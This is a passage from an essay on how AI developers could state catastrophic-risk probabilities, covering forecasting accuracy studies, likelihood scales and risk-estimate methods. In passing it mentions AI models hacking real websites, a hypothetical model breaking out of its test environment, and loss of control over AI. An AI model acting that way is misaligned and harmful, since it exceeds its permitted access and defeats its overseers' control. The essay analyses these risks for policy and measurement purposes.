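(0.6 − 0)² = 0.36 if it does not.

Lower scores are better, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25. Exaggeration makes scores worse on average. If an event has a 60% chance, a forecaster who says 60% can expect a score of 0.24, and one who says 90% can expect 0.33.

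Good calibration alone doesn't make a forecaster useful. Imagine 100 days, with rain on 50 of them. Ana says 50% every day. Beth says 90% on 50 days, 45 of which are wet, and 10% on the other 50, five of which are wet. Both are perfectly calibrated, but only Beth's forecasts help anyone decide whether to carry an umbrella. She has resolution, which is the ability to tell likely events from unlikely ones. Carla sorts the days exactly as Beth does but says 60% and 40%, so her resolution is just as good and her calibration is poor. The average Brier score combines the two qualities:

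average score = uncertainty of the questions − resolution + calibration error.

| Forecaster | Uncertainty | Resolution | Calibration error | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Beth | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0 | 0.09 |
| Carla | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.18 |

Narrow probability bands are worth having if forecasters can tell more likely events from less likely ones within a broad band, for example if the events they put at 75% happen more often than those they put at 60%.

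### Rounding 888,328 forecasts

Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2018), in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, tested this with data from the Good Judgment Project, which took part in forecasting tournaments sponsored by a US intelligence research agency. Between 2011 and 2015, 1,832 volunteers made 888,328 percentage forecasts on 380 questions, such as whether North Korea would detonate a nuclear bomb before a given date. The researchers rounded each forecast to the midpoint of its band on several scales and rescored it. On ODNI's scale, 57% and 78% are both "likely", so both became 67.5%. If the extra detail had been noise, rounding would not have worsened the scores, and it might have improved them by restraining overconfident forecasters.

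The table shows the average increase in the Brier score. Superforecasters are the top 2% of performers each year.

| Forecasters | ODNI's seven bands | Seven equal bands | Three equal bands | Two equal bands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 0.7% | 1.9% | 11.8% | 31.4% |
| Untrained people working alone | 0.5% | 0.5% | 5.9% | 15.0% |
| Trained people in teams | 0.8% | 3.3% | 17.8% | 48.6% |
| Superforecasters | 6.1% | 40.4% | 236.1% | 562.0% |

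Friedman and colleagues correctly conclude that vague expressions consistently reduce accuracy, but for most people the loss from using ODNI's scale was very small. A loss of 0.7% would take the average score from 0.153 to about 0.154. The large losses came from scales with two or three bands, so the study supports adopting a scale like ODNI's more strongly than it supports refining it.

The superforecasters' losses look very large partly because their original scores were so low. A forecast of 2% for an event that doesn't happen scores 0.0004. Rounding it to 25%, the midpoint of the lower of two bands, raises the score to 0.0625, more than 150 times as much. The median loss, which is less sensitive to such cases, was still 142% with two bands.

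The results for low probabilities matter most for AI risk. Rounding to seven equal bands worsened superforecasters' scores by an average of 86% when they had given a probability of 14% or less, but by only about 2% when they had answered close to 50%. According to the US Holocaust Memorial Museum, Friedman noted that the gains from precision were especially large for very rare events. But across all forecasters, rounding these low estimates slightly improved the median score, presumably because many people had said 1% or 2% too readily. Fine distinctions between low probabilities were therefore valuable when the forecaster had proven skill, but of doubtful value otherwise. Nobody has shown whether the staff of AI developers have this skill.

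The average superforecaster could reliably use about eleven levels of probability, the number Kent had abandoned. An hour's training in probability and working in a team both increased the number of levels people could use. Education and numeracy made no clear difference after the researchers accounted for forecasting skill. A developer could therefore train its existing risk assessors instead of recruiting mathematicians.

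The study measures only the accuracy lost to rounding, and it assumes readers take each word to mean the midpoint of its band. In 1961 the US Joint Chiefs of Staff privately put the chance that the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba would succeed at about 30%. They told President Kennedy that it had "a fair chance", which he took to mean that the odds were favourable. His misreading changed the estimate by at least 20 percentage points, while rounding 30% to the midpoint of ODNI's "unlikely" band would have changed it by 2.5.

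### The numbers behind Canadian intelligence reports

The tournament forecasters were volunteers, whereas *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* (Mandel and Barnes, 2014) evaluated forecasts by 15 professionals in the Canadian unit where Barnes had introduced scores out of ten. The numbers appeared only in internal versions of the reports, so policymakers saw only the words. Two experts from outside the unit judged the outcomes of 1,514 forecasts made between March 2005 and December 2011.

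The analysts were on the right side of 50% in 94% of cases. Their average Brier score was 0.074, which breaks down as

0.240 − 0.182 + 0.016 = 0.074.

Their resolution was thus about three-quarters of the highest possible for those questions. Some forecasts were probably easy, such as one that two countries were "very unlikely" to start a war within six months, but the analysts also did well on those that experts considered harder.

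Most of the calibration error came from underconfidence. The correction that best fitted the outcomes turned a forecast of 75% into about 92% and one of 10% into about 0.8%. The scale may partly explain the error at the low end, because it had no step between 0 and 1 in 10. An analyst who put the chance of a war at 1% had to round it to zero or overstate it tenfold.

About a fifth of the numerical forecasts had no clear outcome, usually because the analyst had not defined the event precisely enough. Mandel and Barnes left these out of the main analysis. When they counted them as partly right or unknown, the average score rose only to 0.090. An AI developer that gives a 5% chance of "serious misuse" without defining the term will also have trouble determining whether the event occurred.

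A follow-up, *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence* (Mandel and Barnes, 2017), examined 3,622 forecasts. Translating likelihood terms into numbers made it possible to score 2,013 of them, which again showed very good calibration and resolution but were underconfident. Likelihood terms are evidently precise enough to score if they have agreed numerical values.

### Why a claim of 1% is hard to check

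Volunteers in the tournament made their forecasts an average of 76 days before the question closed, and most of the Canadian forecasts covered a year or less. Neither study shows whether anyone can tell a 1% chance from a 0.1% chance, or forecast an event with no precedent.

Very small probabilities need a great many comparable cases. If an event has a true rate of 1%, the chance of seeing none in 100 independent cases is

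0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 37%.

| True rate | Chance of no event in 100 cases | Chance of no event in 300 cases |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 90% | 74% |
| 1% | 37% | 5% |
| 5% | 0.6% | Almost zero |

If an event never occurs in 100 cases, that is good evidence against a rate of 5%, but the same result would often occur at a rate of 1% and nearly always at 0.1%. Checking a claim of 1% takes several hundred cases, and there are none for catastrophic AI risk.

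The Brier score also barely penalizes errors in very small probabilities. If the true probability is 1% and a developer says 0.1%, the developer's expected score worsens by only (0.01 − 0.001)², or 0.000081. An assessor could therefore understate every catastrophic risk of this size tenfold and still score very well.

### Statements that developers could score

Developers also make claims about more common, nearer-term events. To make such a claim scorable, a developer has to give a probability, a deadline and an event that others can verify. The forecasts in this table are invented.

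| Subject | Forecast | How to settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Capability threshold | 70% that we will treat our next flagship model as High in cybersecurity | The model's system card |
| Safeguard | 20% that testers will get past our biological classifiers on half of a fixed set of requests within six months | A test by an outside evaluator |
| Incident | 10% that one of our models will break into a system outside its test environment during 2027 | An incident log that an auditor can inspect |

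OpenAI came close to making a forecast that could be scored when it said that it expected models to reach High in cybersecurity "in the near future". By February 2026 it was treating GPT-5.3-Codex as High. But the forecast had no deadline or probability, so it could hardly have been proved wrong. In February, Anthropic could have published the probability that it would discover a gap in its biological classifiers within six months, and its August report would have shown whether it did.

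Probabilities in the middle of the scale are much easier to check. If a developer gives a 20% chance to each of fifty unrelated events and twenty of them happen, that is strong evidence that the developer's estimates were too low.

A scoring system could also reward the wrong behaviour. A developer decides for itself whether to treat a model as High, so it can make its forecast come true. Unnoticed incidents would be scored as if they had never happened, so a developer that predicted few incidents would score better if it monitored its models badly. Anthropic, for example, took months to discover that its models had hacked real websites. An outside evaluator should therefore decide whether each forecast came true and check how hard the developer has looked for incidents.

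*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) recommends holding regular tournaments on AI milestones 6 to 24 months away and giving more weight to the people who do well in them. Such forecasts may soon be cheap, because AI systems now equal or beat the best people on ordinary forecasting questions, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*. About a year earlier, though, they did significantly worse on conditional questions, and questions about safeguards are often conditional, such as how likely an attack is if a company releases a model with certain filters.

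### Recent forecasts about AI

People have already made scored forecasts about developers' risk ratings. In a survey about 2025, 421 people, many of them early in their AI careers, predicted whether OpenAI would raise its risk levels in four areas. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* gives the median forecasts and the results.

| Would OpenAI raise the level? | Median forecast | Result |
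|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity, from low to medium | 60% | Yes |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, from medium to high | 30% | Yes |
| Model autonomy, from low to medium | 65% | Yes |
| Persuasion, from medium to high | 40% | No result, because OpenAI removed the category |

The three medians that could be scored have an average Brier score of about 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% every time. Three questions are far too few to judge anyone's skill. They also tested predictions of OpenAI's decisions as well as its models' abilities, because OpenAI sometimes raises a level as a precaution. The fourth question has no result, which is another weakness of using a company's own categories.

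The same people predicted test scores more accurately. They predicted 40% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and the best result was 40.7%. On Cybench, a cybersecurity test, they predicted 62%, but the result was 82%. They expected the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach $16 billion, but it reached $30.4 billion.

Some forecasters also gave ranges that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer. The answer fell within 77% of the ranges for FrontierMath, 70% for Cybench and 58% for revenue. These forecasters were fairly well calibrated about some tests and clearly overconfident about revenue. But each percentage reflects many guesses about a single outcome, so one surprise could make almost everyone look overconfident.

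Superforecasters have not kept their advantage on AI. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament on threats to humanity with 169 experts and superforecasters. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* reports that superforecasters had given the actual outcomes of four questions about AI progress an average probability of 9.7%, compared with 24.6% from the experts. The superforecasters had given AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which it did in July 2025. All four outcomes depended on the pace of AI progress, so they are closer to one large surprise than to four separate ones. Still, skill with low probabilities in geopolitics evidently doesn't guarantee the same skill in AI.

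An earlier experiment, which the researcher Jacob Steinhardt ran from 2021 to 2023, had a similar result. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, superforecasters underestimated progress on AI tests in both years, while machine-learning researchers became better calibrated in the second. Developers' staff might also become better calibrated if they published forecasts and saw how they turned out.

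Accuracy on such questions may be a poor guide to who is right about catastrophe. Across the 38 questions from the 2022 tournament that have been settled, the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between people's accuracy and their beliefs about long-term risks. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who came third in the 2025 survey, has put the chance of an unrecoverable loss of control over AI by the end of 2026 at 0.5%. If it doesn't happen, her Brier score on that question will be 0.000025, and someone who said 5%, ten times her estimate, will score 0.0025. Both scores are very close to 0, the perfect score.

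Forecasters can look for near-term events that would change their long-term estimates. The Forecasting Research Institute worked with 22 people who disagreed about the chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100. The concerned group put it at 20% and the sceptics at 0.12%. Together they looked for questions that could be answered by 2030 and whose answers would shift their estimates the most. A developer could do the same for its own risk rating by listing in advance the test results or incidents that would move it from "low" to "medium" and stating how much each would raise its estimate.

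## What a scale for AI risk would need

The UK government already applies a published likelihood scale, the probability yardstick, to AI. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) uses it for all its judgements. In January 2024 the NCSC judged that AI would "almost certainly" increase the volume and impact of cyber attacks over the next two years. Its *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, published in May 2025, contains forecasts at nearly every level of the yardstick.

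| Forecast | Term | Band |
|---|---|---|
| AI will keep making parts of cyber intrusion more effective and efficient | Almost certain | About 95% to below 100% |
| AI-enabled tools will give more states and groups the ability to break into systems | Highly likely | About 80–90% |
| Critical systems will become more vulnerable to advanced attackers by 2027, if defences lag or do not change | Realistic possibility | About 40% to below 50% |
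| Someone will develop fully automated, end-to-end advanced attacks | Unlikely | About 25–35% |
| Everyone will have access to AI for cyber defence by 2027 | Remote chance | Above 0 to about 5% |

Because the NCSC used a scale, anyone who read "unlikely" as a dismissal in its forecast about automated attacks could look the word up and learn that it meant roughly a three-in-ten chance. Sixteen months after the forecast, OpenAI announced that Astra met its definition of Critical, which covers attacks on well-defended systems without human help. If that is the development the NCSC had in mind, the forecast was still reasonable, since events with a 30% chance happen fairly often.

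The yardstick defines the probability word but not the event or the deadline. The NCSC did not specify whether a demonstration by a developer would count or whether criminals had to use the method, and "to 2027" could mean the start or the end of that year.

A scale also doesn't ensure that authors choose informative events. Five of the seven likelihood terms in the NCSC's key judgements are "almost certainly", and one of those judgements is that insufficient cyber security will increase the opportunity to misuse AI, which would be true in almost any year. The NCSC gives no confidence levels. It prints the yardstick only once, at the front, although experiments found that readers understand the terms much better when the numbers appear beside each one.

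*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), the nearest thing AI has to an IPCC report, does not appear to use a scale. It had guidance from more than 100 experts, including nominees from over 30 countries and international organisations. Its glossary defines "risk" as the combination of the probability and severity of a harm, but neither the glossary nor the introduction defines "likely", "plausible" or any level of confidence.

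Bengio and colleagues describe four scenarios for AI progress up to 2030, ranging from a standstill to systems that match or surpass people at cognitive tasks, and call all four plausible. That word would fit if each scenario had a 25% chance, or if one had 85% and the others 5% each, but a government planning for 2030 would act differently in the two cases.

Readers learn much more when forecasters give numbers. In one pilot study, forecasters estimated the chance that AI progress over the next few years would compress six years of advances into two. The median was 20% among experts in AI forecasting and 8% among superforecasters. Both groups thought this improbable, but the numbers show how much their estimates differed.

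Bengio and colleagues describe the quality of the evidence mostly in prose, with a list of evidence gaps for each topic. They do apply one fixed label, an asterisk on any reference that a for-profit AI company published or whose authors mostly work for such companies. Rating confidence takes more judgement than checking an author's employer, but a team that can apply this rule to its whole bibliography could presumably apply a likelihood scale too.

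### What European and Californian rules require

The EU's AI Act has imposed obligations on providers of general-purpose AI models since August 2, 2025. Providers can comply by following a Code of Practice. The Code is voluntary, but ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) calls it the "default and straightforward means" of demonstrating compliance. The Code's safety and security section applies to the most advanced models, those with "systemic risk". According to Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), the Code requires providers to estimate the probability and severity of every systemic risk they identify.

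The Code is flexible about the form of these estimates. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, report that it accepts a risk score, a matrix, a probability distribution or another adequate format, and that the estimate may be qualitative, quantitative or something in between. They list three of its examples:

| Type of estimate | Example in the Code | What a reader still lacks |
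|---|---|---|
| Qualitative score | "Moderate" or "critical" | Separate values for likelihood and severity |
| Qualitative matrix | "Probability: unlikely" and "impact: high" | The meaning of both words |
| Quantitative matrix | A range of percentages and a range of damage in euros | The period |

A rating like Anthropic's "low" therefore seems acceptable, as long as the provider assessed both probability and severity to reach it. The second example gives probability and severity separately, but its "unlikely" could mean anything from 0 to 45% on the scales that US analysts and the IPCC use. The third is by far the most informative. But if providers left out the period, one could report a chance per year and another a chance per decade.

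California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, requires large developers to publish a framework for managing risk. Under a provision quoted in METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), the framework must describe how the developer approaches incorporating "national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices". The provision doesn't set probability bands or a format for stating probabilities.

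Existing law could help a scale for AI risk spread. If a standards body published one, developers would have to describe their approach to it in their frameworks. A developer could choose not to use the scale, but it would have to say so publicly.

METR wrote its example to show what a framework under both sets of rules might look like. In it, a model reaches one level of cyber risk if it succeeds half the time at attack challenges that would take a median human expert eight hours. A definition like this specifies what a model must do to reach the level, so a developer would only need to add a date and a probability to turn it into a forecast.

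### Words for very small chances

Some AI safety researchers want their field to adopt the IPCC's terms by default, with the number or range in brackets after each one so that readers don't have to look it up in a table. The terms have held up through decades of use in a field where opponents examine every word, and it is convenient for readers if "likely" means the same in a report on AI as in a report on the climate.

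Supporters of calibrated probability language acknowledge that its terms are too coarse for extreme risks. The lowest IPCC band, "exceptionally unlikely", runs from 0 to 1%, so it contains both 0.9% and 0.001%, which differ by a factor of 900. For an event that would kill a million people, a 0.9% probability means 9,000 expected deaths and a 0.001% probability means 10. Supporters respond that numbers matter most at these extremes.

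Adding adverbs would not solve the problem. Duan and colleagues pooled the values people gave to likelihood terms in several earlier studies. The pooled values were 31% for "somewhat unlikely", 25% for "fairly unlikely", 20% for "unlikely" and 12% for "very unlikely". These figures are approximate because the studies asked their questions in different ways. Still, the four phrases cover less than a threefold difference in probability, and a scale for catastrophes has to cover differences of several thousandfold.

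In aviation certification, engineers use "extremely improbable" to mean a chance of about one in a billion per flight hour. If one type of airliner flew 10 million hours a year (an invented figure), a failure at that rate would happen about once a century.

Nobody flies a test aircraft for a billion hours to check this. Engineers can work from data on how often parts fail. In a simplified example, suppose that an aircraft has three independent systems for the same task, any one of which is enough, and that each has a 1-in-1,000 chance of failing during an hour. The chance that all three fail in the same hour is

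0.001 × 0.001 × 0.001 = 0.000000001, or one in a billion.

The result depends on the systems failing for unrelated reasons. A fire that destroys all three at once would make it far too low.

AI has no obvious equivalent of the flight hour. A one-in-a-billion chance of disaster per conversation would mean an average of one disaster a day for a service that handled a billion conversations a day. Counting conversations makes little sense for a risk such as a model escaping its developer's control. Anthropic measured exposure in threat actors and decades in its August estimates for novel weapons, which is reasonable for that threat but not for others. A scale for AI risk therefore has to define a unit of exposure as well as its probability terms, and probably a different unit for each kind of threat.

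AI safeguards are also less likely than aircraft parts to fail independently, because attackers search for the weakest safeguard. An attacker who finds a way past a filter can also share it with others.

Researchers have nevertheless begun to borrow methods from industries like aviation. Nuclear engineers use fault trees, which start from an accident and trace its possible causes, and event trees, which start from a fault and trace its possible outcomes. Ziosi and colleagues describe a similar method for AI. Analysts break a scenario into steps, estimate how often each step would succeed without AI, adjust the estimates using indicators such as models' test results, and combine them. Researchers have applied this method to nine kinds of cyber attack. It should work best for common crimes such as ransomware, for which there is plenty of data. For rare, severe events, Ziosi and colleagues say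 analysts may have to rely on experts' judgement, and that researchers have done little to explore the limits of doing so.

European medicine leaflets also use words for the chance of a side effect. "Very common" means at least 10%, "common" 1–10%, "uncommon" 0.1–1%, "rare" 0.01–0.1% and "very rare" less than 0.01%. Because each step is a factor of ten, the scale has four terms for chances below 10%, while the IPCC scale has only "very unlikely" and "exceptionally unlikely".

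However, lay readers in experiments have greatly overestimated the chances that the medical terms stand for. Their mistake is understandable, because a side effect that 2% of patients get is "common" in a leaflet, while an IPCC author would call the same chance "very unlikely". An AI scale could use medicine's tenfold bands but not its vocabulary, and give the number in the text.

Tenfold bands would also show when an estimate is too wide for a single term. Anthropic's overall estimates for novel weapons ran from 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 50 per decade, which spans "very rare" to "common" on the scale used in medicine leaflets. A developer with an estimate this wide should print the range, because any single term would leave out most of it.

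### Numbers for things that have never happened

A probability estimate for an unprecedented event can look invented. Ziosi and colleagues warn that a score can compress uncertainty and create a false sense of precision, especially when people use it to compare different kinds of risk or allocate resources. A range such as "0.1–1%" avoids most of this problem.

Rough numbers can also improve the reasoning behind a rating. Some developers set out their reasoning in a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a given setting. Suppose that a safety case depends on four claims, all of which must be true. The developer is 99% sure of three of them and 80% sure of the fourth, for example that its monitoring would catch a model that misbehaved. If the claims are independent, the chance that all four are true is

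0.99 × 0.99 × 0.99 × 0.80 ≈ 78%.

Making the first three claims certain would raise the combined probability only to 80%. Raising the fourth from 80% to 90% would bring it to about 87%, so the developer should work on its monitoring. This advice would be the same if the three strong claims were really at 98%. It also doesn't matter much here whether the claims are independent, because the combined probability can't be above 80%, the probability of the weakest claim, or below 77%, which is what it would be if no two claims were ever false together.

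The 78% is confidence in the argument, not the probability that the system is safe, because a system can be safe even when the argument for its safety fails. The calculation also omits any claim that nobody thought of. The staff who say "99%" may be badly overconfident, since they rarely find out how many of their 99% claims were wrong. These are problems with the safety case itself, and leaving out the numbers would make them harder to notice.

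### Disagreement between assessors

A single probability band can hide disagreement among assessors. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) cites a study in which a sceptical group put the chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI at 0.1% and a concerned group put it at 25%. The average is about 12.6%, which a US analyst would call "very unlikely", but neither group believes that figure. If a developer's staff disagreed this much, an honest report would give both estimates and the reasons for them.

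Even when two estimates are close, the right way to combine them depends on where they came from. Lohn considers two experts who put the chance of a catastrophe at 15% and 20%. If their evidence is entirely separate, probability theory gives a combined estimate of

(0.15 × 0.20) ÷ (0.15 × 0.20 + 0.85 × 0.80) = 0.03 ÷ 0.71 ≈ 4%.

This is lower than both experts' estimates because the formula assumes that each started from even odds and then found reasons to think a catastrophe improbable. Someone who knew both sets of reasons should think it even less likely.

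If the experts had read the same articles and weighed them differently, the second opinion would add no new evidence, and the combined figure should lie between their two estimates. Logarithmic pooling, a method similar to averaging, gives about 17%. A developer's assessors mostly look at the same test results, so their case is closer to this one. A company that combined their estimates as if each rested on separate evidence could turn several moderate risk estimates into a very low one.

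### The choice of a convenient band

A company that has to choose a band will be tempted to choose a flattering one. If its staff think a risk is about 1.1%, a small change to one assumption could lower the estimate to 0.9% and turn "very unlikely" into "exceptionally unlikely". The company could also state the risk over a shorter period. A 5% chance over ten years is about 0.5% a year if the risk is constant, so the same risk is "very unlikely" per decade and "exceptionally unlikely" per year.

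This would be harder if a regulator or standards body set the period for each kind of risk and developers printed their range beside the term. Readers who saw "0.7–1.5%" would then know that the estimate was near a boundary. Neither measure would stop a company willing to understate the number itself, and outsiders could seldom prove the understatement from outcomes when the probabilities are very small.

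Outside assessors could check the reasoning, but they may not be independent. Ziosi and colleagues cite research on early AI audits in which the developer chose and paid the assessor, defined the scope, and could sometimes block publication of unfavorable results. Proposed remedies include pooled funding for audits, rotating assessors from a regulator's list, and a legal right to publish critical findings.

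These problems are not a reason to keep undefined words, which leave companies with even more freedom.

### Ignorance and probability

Lohn, who works at CSET, raises a more fundamental objection in his discussion of p(doom), slang for the probability that AI causes an apocalypse. He argues that uncertainty about such events comes mainly from ignorance and that a single probability hides how much ignorance there is. He proposes adding two measures, Belief and Plausibility.

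You have seen three of the die's six sides. One has a star and two are blank. You know nothing about the other three.

- Belief is the strength of the evidence for an outcome. Only one side certainly has a star, so your Belief in rolling a star is 1/6, or 17%.
- Plausibility is what remains after you subtract the evidence against the outcome. Two sides certainly have no star, so the Plausibility of a star is 4/6, or 67%.
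- The gap between them, 3/6, is your ignorance.

If you have to name a probability, you might say 1/3, because one of the three sides you have seen has a star. That assumes the hidden sides are like the ones you have seen. If you gave each hidden side an even chance of having a star, you would say 5/12, or 42%. You can't tell from the sides you have seen which assumption is right. Once you have seen all six sides, Belief, Plausibility and probability are the same number.

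Lohn applies this to AI by dividing an expert's judgement into three parts that add up to 100%: certainty that a catastrophe will happen, certainty that it won't, and ignorance. He calculates the probability from the first two alone:

probability = certainty it will happen ÷ (certainty it will happen + certainty it won't).

Very different states of knowledge can then lie behind the same probability.

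| | Certain it will happen | Certain it won't | Ignorance | Probability | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well-informed expert | 25% | 75% | 0% | 25% | 25% |
| Expert who knows almost nothing | 0.1% | 0.3% | 99.6% | 25% | 99.7% |

A policymaker who heard "25%" from both experts wouldn't know that more research could change the second expert's mind completely but would hardly affect the first. Lohn also shows that the sceptical and concerned groups could in theory have had the same Belief in a catastrophe, even though their probabilities differed 250-fold. They would then have disagreed only about how strong the evidence against a catastrophe is and how much they didn't know.

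The method makes some of the phrases developers already use more exact. "Cannot rule out" means that the Plausibility is above zero, which is a very weak claim. A developer could strengthen it by estimating how much of the danger its tests have excluded.

But Lohn's formula has a weakness that matters for developers' reassurances. Suppose that a company puts the chance of a catastrophe at 1% and claims no ignorance, and that a reader considers the company 70% reliable. Following Lohn's method, the reader multiplies both of the company's certainties by 0.7 and counts the rest as ignorance. She gets 0.7% for a catastrophe, 69.3% against and 30% ignorance. The Plausibility has jumped from 1% to 30.7%, but the probability is still

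0.7 ÷ (0.7 + 69.3) = 1%.

So her distrust has no effect on the probability. That would be fair if the company were as likely to exaggerate the danger as to miss it. If she distrusts the company because it may have overlooked something dangerous, her probability should rise above 1%.

Lohn acknowledges other limitations. Different rules for combining experts' judgements give different and sometimes paradoxical results. Experts may be no better at estimating Belief than probability, and may even be worse because they have had less practice. Plausibility also tends to be high for anything people understand poorly, so it does little to help a government decide which poorly understood danger to spend money on first.

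Lohn advises policymakers to keep asking for probabilities, and also to ask how strong the evidence for the event is and how strong the evidence against it is. A good statement of confidence already gives similar information, and the answers would fit easily beside a likelihood scale. A developer would give its range of probabilities and then explain, in separate sentences, what points towards the harm, what points away from it and what nobody has tested.

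### One statement rewritten

A developer might write in a risk report, "We believe that serious misuse of our model in cyber attacks remains unlikely, although we cannot rule it out."

Here is a fuller version, also invented, which uses the IPCC's bands:

> We estimate a 2–8% likelihood (very unlikely) that during 2027 someone will use our model to carry out a cyber attack that costs its victims more than $100 million and that would not have been possible with other developers' models. We put the chance of an attack of that size using only other developers' models at about 10%. We have low confidence in the first estimate because outside testers had only three weeks to attack our safeguards and we seldom learn which tools criminals used. Our five assessors' best estimates ranged from 1% to 15%. We would raise the range to at least 10% if testers got past the safeguards on half of a fixed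 set of requests, or if we confirmed one such attack that cost more than $10 million. We would lower it to below 2% if two outside teams tried for six months to get past the safeguards and failed.

| Element | Original | Rewritten | Still open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event | "Serious misuse" | An attack that costs over $100 million and needs this model | Who decides whether another model would have been enough |
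| Period | None | 2027 | The risk in later years |
| Baseline | None | About 10% from other developers' models | How good that estimate is |
| Likelihood | "Unlikely" | 2–8% | Whether the true chance is in that range |
| Confidence | "We believe" | Low, for two stated reasons | How far the estimate could be wrong |
| What would change the rating | None | Three results, with numbers | Dangers that no test or incident reveals |

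Only one row of this table uses the likelihood scale. Even in that row, "2–8%" gives most of the information, and the words in brackets mainly help readers compare the statement with others on the same scale. The other improvements came from deciding what the sentence was about. The phrase "cannot rule it out" is gone because a range that starts at 2% already makes that clear.

Readers can use the baseline to work out the total risk. If the two kinds of attack are independent, the chance of at least one in 2027 is about 12–17%. A hospital deciding how much to spend on security needs that figure, because an attack would do it the same harm whichever company's model the attackers used. A regulator deciding whether to restrict this model would care more about the 2–8% figure.

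The assessors' estimates show that at least one assessor thought the risk was nearly twice the top of the published range. Readers couldn't have learned this from the range alone. They may want to know why that estimate was so much higher, and the developer should be able to tell them.

No scale can determine whether a 2–8% chance is acceptable. The developer still has to make that case separately.

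The new version is also about eight times as long as the old one, so journalists will shorten it, and so will the developer in its own summary table. If they keep only "very unlikely", most of the added information will be lost. "A 2–8% chance of a $100 million attack in 2027, with low confidence" would fit in a table and keep the parts that readers are least able to guess.
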